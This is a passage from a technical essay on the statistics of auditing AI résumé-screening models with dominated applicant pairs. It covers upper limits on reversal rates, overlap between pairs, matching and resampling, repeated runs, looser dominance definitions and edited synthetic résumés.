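A model that reverses one dominated pair in 14 would pass this test about 5% of the time. The "rule of three" approximates the upper limit on the reversal rate by dividing 3 by the number of pairs, which gives 7.7% here. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the rule's use in medicine, where some researchers recommend reporting an upper limit on the rate of complications that have not yet occurred.

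An audit that counts zero cases in 39 pairs should report "fewer than 7.4%", the upper limit at the 95% level, instead of "0%". *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description, also reports an upper limit when a sample contains no matches. It uses a 90% level, which would lower the limit for 39 pairs to about 6%, so the auditor should state the level too.

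Measuring how often reversals happen takes more pairs than detecting one. An auditor needs about 750 independent pairs to estimate a 2% reversal rate to within one percentage point. Comparing a model that reverses 5% of pairs with recruiters who reverse 2% takes nearly 600 pairs for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer may be enough if the model and the recruiters judge the same pairs and tend to find the same ones difficult.

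### Pairs that share an applicant

All these numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent, and natural pairs are not. If A dominates 12 other applicants and the model misreads A's résumé, that one mistake can produce 12 reversals. If the model reads the résumé correctly, the 12 correct results are also largely one piece of evidence.

Such overlaps are common because the same all-round strong and all-round weak applicants appear repeatedly in the pairs. With ten independent criteria, two dominated pairs share their dominating applicant $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 18, times as often as they would if dominance were spread evenly over the pool, and they share their dominated applicant equally often.

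Chains, in which A dominates B and B dominates C, are much rarer. Ilienko and Jin give the probability of a chain as $6^{-d}$ for $d$ criteria, compared with $4^{-d}$ for two pairs with nobody in common. With ten criteria, chains are about 58 times rarer than if pairs were spread evenly among applicants. An applicant who appears in many pairs is nearly always the stronger one in all of them or the weaker one in all.

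In the pool of 200, the 39 pairs come from only about 20 dominating and 20 dominated applicants. A typical pair shares its dominating applicant with 3.4 other pairs and its dominated applicant with another 3.4. If the pairs were spread evenly, each number would be 0.2.

How much this matters depends on how similar the results are in pairs that share an applicant. Let $N$ be the number of dominated pairs, $s$ the average number of other pairs with which a pair shares an applicant, and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two such pairs. The pairs are then worth about as much as

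$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + s\rho}$$

independent ones. This adapts a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the divisor for groups of $m$ related observations is $1 + (m-1)\rho$. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, used the standard version to estimate that its 8,387 observations were worth about 870 independent ones, although the correlation within groups was only 0.066.

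The table shows the adapted formula's results for two pools with ten independent criteria. The limits are the highest reversal rates that remain plausible if the auditor finds no reversals.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective pairs, 200 applicants | Limit | Effective pairs, 1,000 applicants | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 7.4% | 976 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 12% | 219 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 21% | 86 | 3.4% |

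The larger pool has 25 times as many pairs, but with a correlation of 0.1 it has less than ten times as many effective pairs. In very large pools, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of applicants, while the effective number grows only in proportion to the number of applicants. One pool of 2,000 has ten times as many dominated pairs as ten pools of 200 combined, but only about twice as many effective pairs. The ten pools may be better, because they also show whether the result holds for more than one job.

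*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large the effect can be when language models are tested on maths problems. It studied problems written from templates, each of which yields many similar problems. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each.

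Ignoring the overlap can also produce false discoveries. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed pilot data in which three models reviewed the same software changes. Treating every review as independent made an effect appear significant (p = 0.044). Grouping the reviews by software change raised the p-value to 0.19.

### Choosing pairs that don't overlap

The simplest remedy is to keep only pairs that have no applicant in common. In graph theory terms, each applicant is a dot, and a line joins the two applicants in every dominated pair. A set of lines that share no dots is called a matching, and Edmonds' blossom algorithm finds the largest one.

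The algorithm is worth using because picking pairs one by one can yield fewer disjoint pairs. For example, if A dominates X and Y but B dominates only X, an auditor who starts by pairing A with X has nobody left to pair with B. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives two pairs.

If the model scores each applicant separately, two disjoint pairs share no scores, so the formulas for independent pairs are a reasonable guide. But a pool of $n$ applicants can't contain more than $n/2$ disjoint pairs, however many dominated pairs it has. The 299 pairs needed for a reversal rate of 1% therefore require at least 598 applicants, and the 2,995 needed for 0.1% require at least 5,990.

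In the pool of 90 applicants, at most 45 of the 505 comparable pairs are disjoint. Even if none of those 45 were reversed, a reversal rate as high as 6.4% would still be plausible. The pool of 200 has only about 20 dominating applicants, so it yields at most about 20 disjoint pairs, and finding no reversals in them would leave a rate as high as about 14% plausible.

The auditor should choose the disjoint pairs before seeing the model's decisions, since a different matching could easily keep or lose a reversal. Matching also counts an applicant who dominates 12 others only once, the same as an applicant who dominates one, so the reversal rate among disjoint pairs can differ from the rate among all pairs.

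To look for a single reversal, the auditor can search all 505 pairs, including those that share an applicant. Disjoint pairs are needed only to support a claim about how rare reversals are. If several reversals turn up, the number of different applicants involved is more informative than the number of pairs.

### Resampling applicants

If the auditor finds some reversals, they can use every pair and still allow for the overlap by resampling applicants. For a pool of 200, the auditor draws 200 applicants at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. If the draw includes A twice and B three times, their pair counts six times. The auditor calculates the reversal rate for this new pool and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the rates form an approximate 95% range.

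A formula can replace the simulation. Statisticians call data about pairs with shared members dyadic data, the subject of Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*. For a reversal rate $\hat r$ among $N$ pairs, this approach gives

$$\text{variance of } \hat r \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,\,q}(x_p - \hat r)(x_q - \hat r),$$

where $x_p$ is 1 if pair $p$ is a reversal and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every combination of two pairs that share an applicant, including each pair with itself. If reversals cluster around the same applicants, the extra terms are mostly positive and the variance rises.

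Chen and Xiao show how much resampling can widen the 95% range, although they resampled whole occupations instead of single applicants. They invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé, which gives roughly 1,000 comparisons between a stronger and a weaker candidate. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored the stronger candidate higher in 62% of them. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% range would be about 6 percentage points wide, but resampling the occupations gave a range 20 points wide, from 51% to 71%.

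Resampling fails when there are no reversals, because every new pool then has none either and the range runs from zero to zero. It also gives ranges that are too narrow when a few applicants account for most of the pairs. When Qiu resampled templates in tests with only ten, ranges meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. With coding tasks from only two sources, they did so 53% of the time. A pool with about 20 dominating applicants is probably also at risk.

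### Why natural pairs are easy

Even a large number of independent natural pairs can make a bad model look good, because the applicants in each pair are so far apart. An applicant who dominates a rival on ten criteria must be ahead on all ten, and those leads add up to a large overall gap.

Suppose each rating is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the criteria are independent. The applicant who is ahead on a criterion leads by 1/3 on average, so the average margin of a dominated pair on $d$ criteria is $d/3$. For two random applicants, the difference in total score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/6}$. Measured in those standard deviations, the average margin is

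$$\frac{d/3}{\sqrt{d/6}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{3}} \approx 0.82\sqrt{d}.$$

The two applicants in a dominated pair are typically 1.6 standard deviations apart when there are four criteria and 2.6 when there are ten. Only about 1% of random pairs are at least 2.6 standard deviations apart, which is roughly the gap between applicants at the 97th and 3rd percentiles of the pool. About 68% of random pairs are less than one standard deviation apart, compared with well under 1% of dominated pairs on ten criteria.

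Margins are smaller when the criteria are correlated. For ten normally distributed criteria, the average margin is about 1.7 standard deviations if every two criteria have a correlation of 0.5. Coarse ratings also reduce the average margin, to about 2.1 standard deviations for ten independent criteria rated from 1 to 5, but most of the pairs found with these ratings would not be dominated on a finer scale.

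A model with serious faults can rank pairs like these correctly. One that considers only writing never reverses a dominated pair, and even one that counts good writing against applicants can reverse very few. Suppose a model adds up nine ratings and subtracts the tenth, for writing. In a dominated pair with uniformly distributed ratings, the leads on the other nine criteria nearly always outweigh the lead on writing, so the model reverses fewer than 3 pairs in 100,000. If it subtracts three times the writing rating instead, it still reverses only about 3% of pairs. Both versions would misrank every pair of applicants who differ only in their writing.

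Faults that affect all applicants are also hard to detect with dominated pairs. Suppose half of the variation in a model's scores reflects the applicants' total ratings, and the other half reflects something irrelevant, such as the layout of the résumé. This model would put 25% of random pairs in the wrong order by total rating, but it would reverse only about 7.9% of dominated pairs when there are four criteria and 1.3% when there are ten. Castleman and colleagues likewise found fewer errors when the gap in qualifications was larger.

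The auditor therefore can't treat a low reversal rate among natural pairs as the model's error rate for applicants in general. The auditor should report the average margin alongside the reversal rate, and show the model's results on the closest pairs separately. Matching algorithms can help by giving priority to close pairs when choosing disjoint ones.

### Repeating the runs

A single run of the model can't show whether a reversal is random or stable. Two models could each reverse 100 of 1,000 dominated pairs in one run, the first because it has a 10% chance of reversing any pair and the second because it always reverses the same 100. After three runs, the first would have reversed only about one pair every time, while the second would have reversed all 100. Something consistent clearly leads the second model to favour certain dominated applicants, whereas the first may be erratic.

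The audit should report both results. If the employer runs the model once per applicant, the single-run rate shows how often applicants will suffer a reversal, whatever its cause, but only the stable reversals are evidence about the criteria.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many runs an auditor needs. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the most common verdict on the same pair. Each model was unanimous on about 30% of the pairs, but on another 28%, more than a fifth of the runs disagreed with the most common verdict. It took 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

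Natural dominated pairs may need fewer runs. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and notes that obvious differences would have made the models look more consistent. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, which probably caused some of the disagreement. Running each order equally often would separate the effect of order from the rest of the disagreement.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency in Yagubyan's tests but did not remove it. Part of the variation comes from the hardware, as small numerical differences change the probabilities of a model's next word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these changes were significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when the probabilities are in that middle range.

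The auditor also has to allow for having searched many pairs. Suppose the model is indifferent between the applicants in each of 1,000 pairs and picks one at random each time. If each pair is run 20 times, the dominated applicant will win at least 15 times in about 20 pairs. Requiring at least 18 wins reduces the expected number of such pairs to 0.2. Raw counts of violations can also mislead in studies of human choices. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found apparent violations of dominance in 15.6% of comparisons between options with several attributes, but none were statistically significant.

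Another safeguard is to find the reversals with one set of runs and confirm them with another. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) did this with decisions by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on invented résumés. In ordinary screening with one call to the model, 71 borderline applications passed three times out of three. In three more runs, only 60 of the 71 passed every time. An auditor who stopped after the first three runs would have called all 71 decisions stable.

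Repeating runs can't make up for a lack of pairs. If $\rho_r$ is the correlation between two runs on the same pair, and each pair has $R$ runs, the variance of the average result over $N$ independent pairs is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\rho_r + \frac{1-\rho_r}{R}\right).$$

More runs shrink only the second term, so even infinitely many help no more than multiplying the number of pairs by $1/\rho_r$. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a set of coding tasks. At 0.59, unlimited runs help as much as having 1.7 times as many tasks, and at 0.95 they help only as much as having 5% more tasks.

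Running 39 pairs 20 times each produces 780 results. An auditor who saw no reversals and treated all 780 as independent would report a limit of 0.4% instead of 7.4%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units, not the number of responses. The same caution applies to Roy and colleagues' 16,800 evaluations, which come from four models reading 210 résumés 20 times each. Those résumés are variants of 14 originals, one per job, so the evaluations show little about how much results would differ between applicants for the same job.

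A reversal can also appear consistently with one wording of the applications but disappear with another. When Chen and Xiao changed how the résumés were presented but kept the qualifications the same, Llama 3.1 8B changed 29.6% of its pairwise decisions, even with the prompt format that gave the best results. Repeated runs on identical text would not reveal this sensitivity. If the reversal disappears when the auditor rewords both applications, the wording is a likelier explanation than how the model weighs the criteria.

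### Calculating the chance of catching a fault

The number of pairs, their overlap and their margins all affect whether an audit can succeed, so the auditor should combine them before paying for the runs. For the model whose scores are half irrelevant, the table shows the chance of seeing at least one reversal among 200 applicants. It assumes independent criteria without ties and a correlation of 0.1 between the results of pairs that share an applicant.

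| Criteria | Dominated pairs | Effective pairs | Average margin | Reversal rate | Chance of at least one reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,488 | 282 | 1.6 | 7.9% | over 99% |
| 6 | 622 | 139 | 2.0 | 4.2% | over 99% |
| 8 | 155 | 61 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 76% |
| 10 | 39 | 23 | 2.6 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 12 | 10 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.7% | 5% |

The model puts a quarter of random pairs in the wrong order whether there are six criteria or ten. The audit is almost certain to find a reversal with six criteria, but with ten it will miss the fault three times out of four. To have a 95% chance of finding a reversal with ten criteria, the auditor would need about 1,060 applicants.

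The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and an auditor usually has too few reversals to measure it. Simulation avoids the guess when the model scores applicants one at a time. The auditor starts from the actual ratings and picks a fault that the audit should catch, such as a penalty for good writing. The auditor then simulates a score for each applicant with that fault built in, adds random variation, and counts the reversals among the dominated pairs. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often the audit would catch the fault. The simulation accounts for the overlap between pairs because it uses the same score for an applicant in every pair that includes them.

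*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, also favours simulation over standard formulas, because repeated answers from one model are not independent. It reports that a NIST (the US standards agency) publication on AI evaluation recommends the same approach. A small pilot can provide an estimate of how much random variation to add. Qiu tested such planning on the maths problems, using 15 of the original questions to predict how much the spread of scores would widen if a test were concentrated on ten templates. The typical prediction was a factor of 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52, though individual pilots were off by up to 16%.

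The simulation should cover the whole procedure, including the second rating and the rule for calling a reversal stable, since both reduce the number of reversals that count. If the procedure has a 25% chance in the simulation of catching a fault that would matter to the employer, finding no reversals is weak evidence that the fault is absent, and the auditor needs more pairs or closer ones.

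## Loosening the definition of dominance to find more pairs

An auditor who has no more applicants to rate can still get more pairs, and closer ones, by accepting pairs in which A does not quite dominate B. However, these pairs support a weaker conclusion. If A dominates B in the ordinary sense and the system ranks B first, the system cannot be following any rule whose score rises with each criterion. Under a looser definition, some of those rules rank B first, and the employer can say that the system follows one of them.

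The examples below use the pool of 1,000 applicants with ten independent, continuous criteria, where ordinary dominance gives 976 dominated pairs. Examples that depend on how the ratings are distributed use a uniform distribution from 0 to 100.

Looser definitions add less evidence than one would expect from the number of pairs. Only about 235 applicants in this pool are dominated, so the pool has at most about 235 disjoint pairs, and no definition can raise that number above 500. The smaller margins may therefore be more useful to the auditor than the extra pairs.

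### Merging criteria into groups

Suppose the auditor sorts the ten criteria into five groups of two, such as Python and SQL under "technical skill", and averages the two ratings in each group. A then needs to dominate B only on the five averages. If the ten criteria are independent, the five averages are too, so the share of comparable pairs is $2^{1-5}$ instead of $2^{1-10}$. That gives about 31,200 pairs, and three groups would give about 125,000.

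The averages hide trade-offs inside each group. If A has a 5 for Python and a 1 for SQL, and B has a 2 and a 3, A has the higher technical average, 3 to 2.5. But a system that gives SQL more than 1.5 times the weight of Python would rate B higher on technical skill, which may be right for a job that involves writing SQL all day.

How often this happens depends on how uneven the system's weights are. With normally distributed ratings, a system that gives one criterion in each group twice the weight of the other would choose B in only about 40 of the 31,200 pairs. A system that considers just one of the ten criteria would choose B in a quarter of the pairs. Neither system breaks any rule that the ten original criteria impose, so whenever the system chooses B, the auditor should return to the original ratings, work out what weights would justify the choice, and ask the employer whether they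 are plausible.

This problem disappears if the employer's rubric defines technical skill as the average of the two ratings. It is also smaller if the two criteria are closely related. Two independent criteria favour different applicants in half of all pairs, but two criteria with a correlation of 0.9 do so in only 14%. Merging closely related criteria therefore hides few trade-offs, but it also adds few dominated pairs, because the second criterion rarely prevented dominance. The large gains come from merging unrelated criteria, which also hides the most trade-offs.

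Dropping a criterion is cruder than averaging it with others, which keeps some of its influence. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) mentions methods that discard goals closely correlated with others. If an audit does this, the employer can say that the discarded criterion decided the matter.

### Ignoring small disadvantages

The auditor can also ignore any disadvantage below a stated tolerance. A then counts as dominating B if A is ahead on at least one criterion and never more than $\delta$ behind. With ratings from 0 to 100, and $\delta$ written as a fraction of the scale, the comparable share is approximately

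$$2\left[1 - \frac{(1-\delta)^2}{2}\right]^{d}.$$

A tolerance of 5 points gives about 2,470 pairs, 10 points gives 5,560, and 20 points gives 21,100.

A natural way to set the tolerance is to measure how much two raters differ on the same applicant. Both this difference and the gap between two different applicants' ratings contain two rating errors, so if the errors are independent, the spread of the differences also shows how far off the gap could be.

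Suppose the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. In this pool, that puts two applicants in the wrong order on a criterion about 5% of the time, as in the earlier example. If A and B are actually equal, A's rating will fall more than about 10 points below B's only 5% of the time, which suggests a tolerance of 10 points.

Because of rating errors, only about 60% of the truly dominated pairs look dominated in the ratings. This tolerance raises that share to about 97%, but fewer than a fifth of the pairs that now qualify are truly dominated.

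Rating error is therefore a reason to rate the criterion again, not to assume that the disadvantage is imaginary. If B's rating is 5 points higher than A's, B is still about 79% likely to be really ahead. To keep the pair without another rating, the auditor needs the employer to agree that a difference of this size shouldn't matter. (The same goes for unresolved ties on a coarse scale.)

Even then, a system could prefer B by putting enormous weight on the criterion where B is slightly ahead. How enormous is easy to calculate. Add up A's leads, add up A's disadvantages, and divide:

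$$K = \frac{\text{total of A's leads}}{\text{total of A's disadvantages}}.$$

If A's total lead is $K$ times its total deficit, A has the higher score under every weighted sum in which the heaviest criterion weighs less than $K$ times as much as the lightest. This holds even in the worst case for A, where every criterion on which A trails gets the heaviest weight and every criterion on which A leads gets the lightest. With a tolerance of 10 points, A typically leads by about 280 points in total and trails by about 8, so $K$ is around 36. Few employers would want to defend weighting one criterion 36 times as heavily as another.

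The tolerance applies only to direct comparisons. If A is 10 points behind B on writing, and B is 10 points behind C, then A is 20 points behind C, so the auditor can't combine the two pairs to conclude that A should rank above C.

### Allowing one adverse criterion

A looser definition lets A be worse on one criterion by any amount. Schibler and Suri (2017), in *K-Dominance in Multidimensional Data*, study this idea as k-dominance, where one option must be at least as good as another on $k$ of the $d$ criteria and better on at least one. They want it for the opposite purpose, to shorten long lists of undominated options. Among 21,961 seasons by professional basketball players, scored on 17 measures, more than 1,400 were undominated, too many to help in choosing the ten best.

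With ten criteria, there is one way for A to lead on all of them and ten ways to lead on all but one. Either applicant can be the one ahead, so the comparable share is

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 2.1\%,$$

or about 10,700 pairs. Allowing two adverse criteria would give about 54,600.

It may seem obvious that an applicant who is better on nine criteria out of ten should win. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, calls it "a very good bet" that a weighted sum agrees. The calculation behind this assumes that each criterion moves the difference in score by a random amount between 0 and 1. B then wins only if one such amount exceeds the sum of nine others, which has probability $1/10!$, or about 1 in 3.6 million. (The paper's normal approximation makes it about 6%, but only because it gives the sum far too large a variance.)

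This assumption is reasonable only if no criterion matters much more than the rest. In a typical pair with one adverse criterion, $K$ is about 9. If that criterion is a required language, an employer may well give it nine times as much weight as each of the others. If so, a system that weights the language heavily makes no error in choosing B.

The auditor can test this defence by grouping the pairs in which the system chose B by their adverse criterion. A system that considers only writing would choose B in about 976 of the 10,700 pairs, and writing would be the adverse criterion in all of them. If the adverse criterion is writing in some of the pairs where the system chose B and experience in others, heavy weight on writing can't explain all of those choices.

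Two choices can be enough to rule out every weighted sum. Suppose A trails B by one point on writing and leads by at least one point on everything else. If the system still picks B, writing must weigh more than all the other criteria together, including experience. Now suppose that in a second pair, the stronger applicant trails by one point on experience and leads by at least one point on everything else. If the system picks the weaker applicant here too, experience must weigh more than writing, which contradicts the first result. Holistic weighing could still produce both choices because it doesn't have to use the same weights for every applicant.

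#### Running in circles

Schibler and Suri also point out that k-dominance does not carry over from one pair to the next, because the criteria on which one applicant is at least as good can differ from pair to pair. It can even run in a circle. Suppose three applicants tie on seven criteria and have these ratings on the other three:

| Applicant | Technical skill | Experience | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
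| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 2 |

P beats Q on skill and experience, Q beats R on skill and writing, and R beats P on experience and writing. Each is at least as good as the next on nine of the ten criteria. Any ranking of the three will appear to get at least one pair wrong, so a circle like this can make a perfect system look faulty.

Circles are much harder to form without ties. Every criterion on which the applicants differ must be adverse at least once around the circle, and each step allows only one adverse criterion. With ten criteria and no ties, a circle therefore needs at least ten applicants. Coarse ratings create ties, which allow smaller circles, as the example shows.

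Circles form more easily under still looser definitions. Corne and Knowles discuss a relation called "favour", under which one option beats another if it is better on more criteria than it is worse on. Favour would decide about 377,000 of the 499,500 pairs in the pool, but three applicants could then form a circle even without ties. Corne and Knowles give an example with four options and six criteria.

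The simplest remedy is to require that A also have the higher total rating. No circle can then form, because a total can't keep rising all the way round. P, Q and R all have the same total, so none of their pairs would qualify. With one adverse criterion and no ties, this requirement should remove fewer than one of the 10,700 pairs.

Alternatively, the auditor can choose in advance one criterion on which the dominant applicant may be worse. This is ordinary dominance on the other nine criteria, so it can't produce cycles either, but it gives only about 1,950 pairs.

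### Using a stated order of importance

Employers can often rank criteria by importance without being able to say how much more one matters than another. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2005) gives the example of a hiring committee whose members disagree about the exact weights but agree on their order. That order alone is enough to identify the better applicant in a large share of pairs.

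The auditor lists the criteria from most to least important and adds up each applicant's ratings along the list. A has *cumulative dominance* over B if A's running total is never lower than B's and is higher at least once. The first section's A and B stopped being a dominated pair when B got a higher rating for teamwork. If teamwork is the least important criterion, the running totals bring the pair back:

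| | Technical skill | Experience | Writing | Teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's rating | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B's rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A's running total | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| B's running total | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

Baucells and colleagues prove that A scores at least as high as B under every set of weights that never rises along the list if, and only if, A's running total is never lower. They credit the result to earlier work by Kirkwood and Sarin. Let $\Delta_i$ be A's lead on criterion $i$, negative if A is behind, and let $T_i$ be the sum of the first $i$ leads. The difference between the two scores is then

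$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i \Delta_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,T_i + w_d T_d.$$

If the weights never rise, each $w_i - w_{i+1}$ is at least zero. If A's running totals are never lower than B's, each $T_i$ is at least zero, so the sum is also at least zero. For the converse, suppose A's running total is lower than B's after the first three criteria. Giving those three equal weight and the rest none puts B ahead.

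Cumulative dominance is ordinary dominance applied to running totals, taken in order of importance, so it can't produce a cycle in which A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If A cumulatively dominates B, A also ranks higher under a system that decides on the most important criterion where the two differ and ignores the rest. A must be ahead on that criterion, or A's running total would be lower there.

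#### Why so many pairs qualify

A's leads behave like the steps of a random walk. Each moves the running total up or down, and A qualifies if the walk never goes below its starting point. Berger and Béthencourt (2023), in *An application of Sparre Andersen's fluctuation theorem*, revisit a classic formula for this probability. It holds for independent steps from any one distribution that is symmetric around zero and has no ties. The difference between two applicants' ratings is always symmetric, so the formula applies if the criteria are independent and their ratings are spread in the same way. Either applicant can be the one ahead, so the comparable share is

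$$2 \times \frac{1}{4^{d}}\binom{2d}{d} = 2\prod_{k=1}^{d}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2k}\right).$$

With ten criteria, 35.2% of pairs qualify, or about 176,000. Adding the tenth criterion removes one in 20 of the qualifying pairs, compared with half under ordinary dominance. *On the first positive position of a random walker* (2025) gives the chance that a given applicant in a pair dominates the other as about $1/\sqrt{\pi d}$ for long lists of criteria. With 20 criteria, the pool still has about 125,000 qualifying pairs, compared with about one under ordinary dominance. For a vacancy with 90 applicants and ten criteria, the looser definition raises the number of pairs from about 8 to about 1,400.

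Even more pairs may qualify in real pools. If ratings are normally distributed and every two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, more than half of all pairs qualify. Ties can also raise the share, since Berger and Béthencourt prove that with ties the chance of never falling behind is at least as high as the formula gives.

Şimşek counted both kinds of dominance in 51 real data sets with 3 to 21 criteria, on subjects from biology to sports. In the median data set, ordinary dominance held in 16% of pairs and cumulative dominance in 62%. When Şimşek split each criterion into high and low values, the medians were 54% and 89%. These figures include pairs with identical values. The criteria's order of importance came from a formula fitted to the outcomes, so an auditor who uses an employer's stated order may find somewhat different percentages.

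#### What the order takes for granted

Running totals make sense only if a point is comparable across criteria. Suppose A is one point ahead on skill and one year behind on experience. A's running total starts 1 ahead, then drops to level if experience is measured in years, or to 11 behind if it is measured in months. Şimşek dealt with this by rescaling every criterion to run from 0 to 1. An auditor can do the same, but should show the employer the rescaled criteria before asking for the order of importance.

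The proof also assumes that the system adds up weighted ratings, so it may not apply to holistic weighing. If applicant A has ratings of 5, 3 and 1 and applicant B has 3 on everything, the running totals are 5, 8 and 9 for A and 3, 6 and 9 for B, so A has cumulative dominance. But an employer who wants no weak spots would prefer B, and so would a system that multiplies the ratings, because the product is 15 for A and 27 for B.

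Milder interactions may not matter much. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* (Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia, 2014) starts with an ordinary weighted sum and adds terms that multiply criteria together. It proves that an option that cumulatively dominates all the others still comes first if the criteria are yes-or-no. It found no such guarantee for continuous criteria, but in its simulations the same result was "essentially always true". An employer who appeals to interactions should therefore have to say which ones, and whether they are strong enough to put B first.

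The auditor must also fix the order of the criteria before looking at the system's decisions. If A has a higher total than B, listing the criteria from A's biggest lead to A's biggest disadvantage always gives A cumulative dominance. An auditor who chose the order afterwards could therefore make almost any choice look like a failure.

This version works best when the model's own rationales consistently rank the criteria in the same order, such as technical skill first, then experience, then writing. The auditor can take that order from one batch of applicants and test it on another, and the employer can't object that the auditor invented the priorities. If the model then reliably chooses B, its choice contradicts the stated order, unless it combines the criteria in some way other than adding them up.

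The rationales often identify only the most important criterion. In that case, if A's lead on that criterion is at least as large as the total of A's deficits on the others, A wins under every weighted sum that gives that criterion the largest weight. This test doesn't require ranking the other nine criteria, and it still gives about 22,800 pairs.

### Comparing the versions

The table orders the looser definitions by how many pairs they find. The average margin is in standard deviations, as before, and is generally smaller for looser definitions. The last column shows which ways of weighing the criteria can't explain a stable choice of B if the ratings are correct.

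| Version | Pairs | Average margin | What a choice of B still rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dominance | 976 | 2.6 | Every rule whose score rises with each criterion |
| Tolerance of 10 points | 5,560 | 2.1 | Weighted sums, unless some criterion weighs at least $K$ times as much as another (typically about 36) |
| One adverse criterion | 10,700 | 2.1 | Weighted sums, unless the adverse criterion weighs at least $K$ times as much as another (typically about 9) |
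| Most important criterion known | 22,800 | 1.9 | Weighted sums that give this criterion the largest weight |
| Five merged groups | 31,200 | 1.8 | Every rule whose score rises with each group average, including rules with interactions between groups |
| Full order of importance known | 176,000 | 1.1 | Weighted sums whose weights never rise from the first criterion to the last |

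## Building synthetic dominated pairs

Each of these looser definitions adds pairs but gives the employer a new excuse. An auditor can avoid this by making the pairs. If the auditor takes a résumé, adds one qualification that the job calls for and changes nothing else, the edited résumé dominates the original in the ordinary sense.

Creating pairs by editing résumés lets the auditor choose how many to test. A vacancy with 90 applicants yields at most 45 natural pairs if each applicant appears in only one, but editing each of the 90 résumés yields 90 pairs. If the system reverses none of them, the highest plausible reversal rate is 3.3%, compared with 6.4% for 45 natural pairs. The 3.3% figure applies only to the kinds of edit the auditor made.

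The auditor also chooses the margin between the two applicants. A system that subtracts points for good writing rarely reverses natural pairs, because their margins are so wide, but apart from random variation it would reverse every synthetic pair that differs only in writing.

Everything else in the two résumés can stay the same, so that layout, employers and dates can't explain a reversal. But the audit then misses any fault that involves those features. The system in the earlier example, which bases half of each score on something irrelevant such as layout, would rank all of these pairs correctly.

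### Making a pair

Researchers often start with a base résumé that meets only the job's requirements. For a backend software engineer, Roy and colleagues used a résumé that listed three years of programming and experience with web interfaces (REST APIs), databases (SQL) and automated testing. Deleting the SQL experience produces a weaker applicant, while adding experience with Docker, a software-packaging tool, produces a stronger one because the employer prefers that experience but doesn't require it.

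The dataset starts with one base résumé for each of 14 jobs and varies three required and three preferred qualifications. It includes a version for every combination of required qualifications removed and every combination of preferred qualifications added. With the base, that gives 15 versions per job, and one applicant dominates the other in 87 of the 105 possible pairs. The other 18 pairs are incomparable, such as an applicant without SQL and one without testing. The 14 jobs therefore provide 1,218 dominated pairs, but these come from only 14 base résumés, so an auditor would learn more from editing several hundred different résumés a few times each.

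If the system only gives shortlisting decisions, the base résumé should be close to the borderline. Roy and colleagues compared MiniMax-M3's scores with its decisions across all jobs and found that a cutoff of 53 matched the decisions best. This may be why MiniMax-M3 shortlisted the backend engineer even without three required qualifications, since that version of the résumé still averaged 59.5. The best cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 73, so a résumé that is borderline for one model can be safe for another.

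The edit has to change all the evidence for a qualification. If a résumé no longer mentions SQL but still describes designing database tables, a reader will probably assume the applicant knows SQL. Such leftover evidence may explain some of the deletions that the models in that study did not detect. An auditor who changes the years of experience must also change the employment dates.

Where the qualification appears in the résumé also matters. Castleman and colleagues found 28 cases in which the changed qualification appeared only in the summary at the top. Models chose the better applicant in about two thirds of these cases, compared with 83% when the qualification appeared in the body.

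Someone who did not make the edit should then compare the two versions, especially if a language model did the editing. In one of Castleman and colleagues' examples, a product manager's résumé was supposed to gain a relevant degree and experience with automation. The model added both, but it replaced a business degree with one in computer science and dropped a bullet point about managing vendors' service agreements and budgets. An employer who cares about budgets could call the two applicants incomparable. The instruction to keep the new résumé within about 10% of the original's length may have caused these omissions, because the easiest way to make room for a new qualification is to remove an old one.

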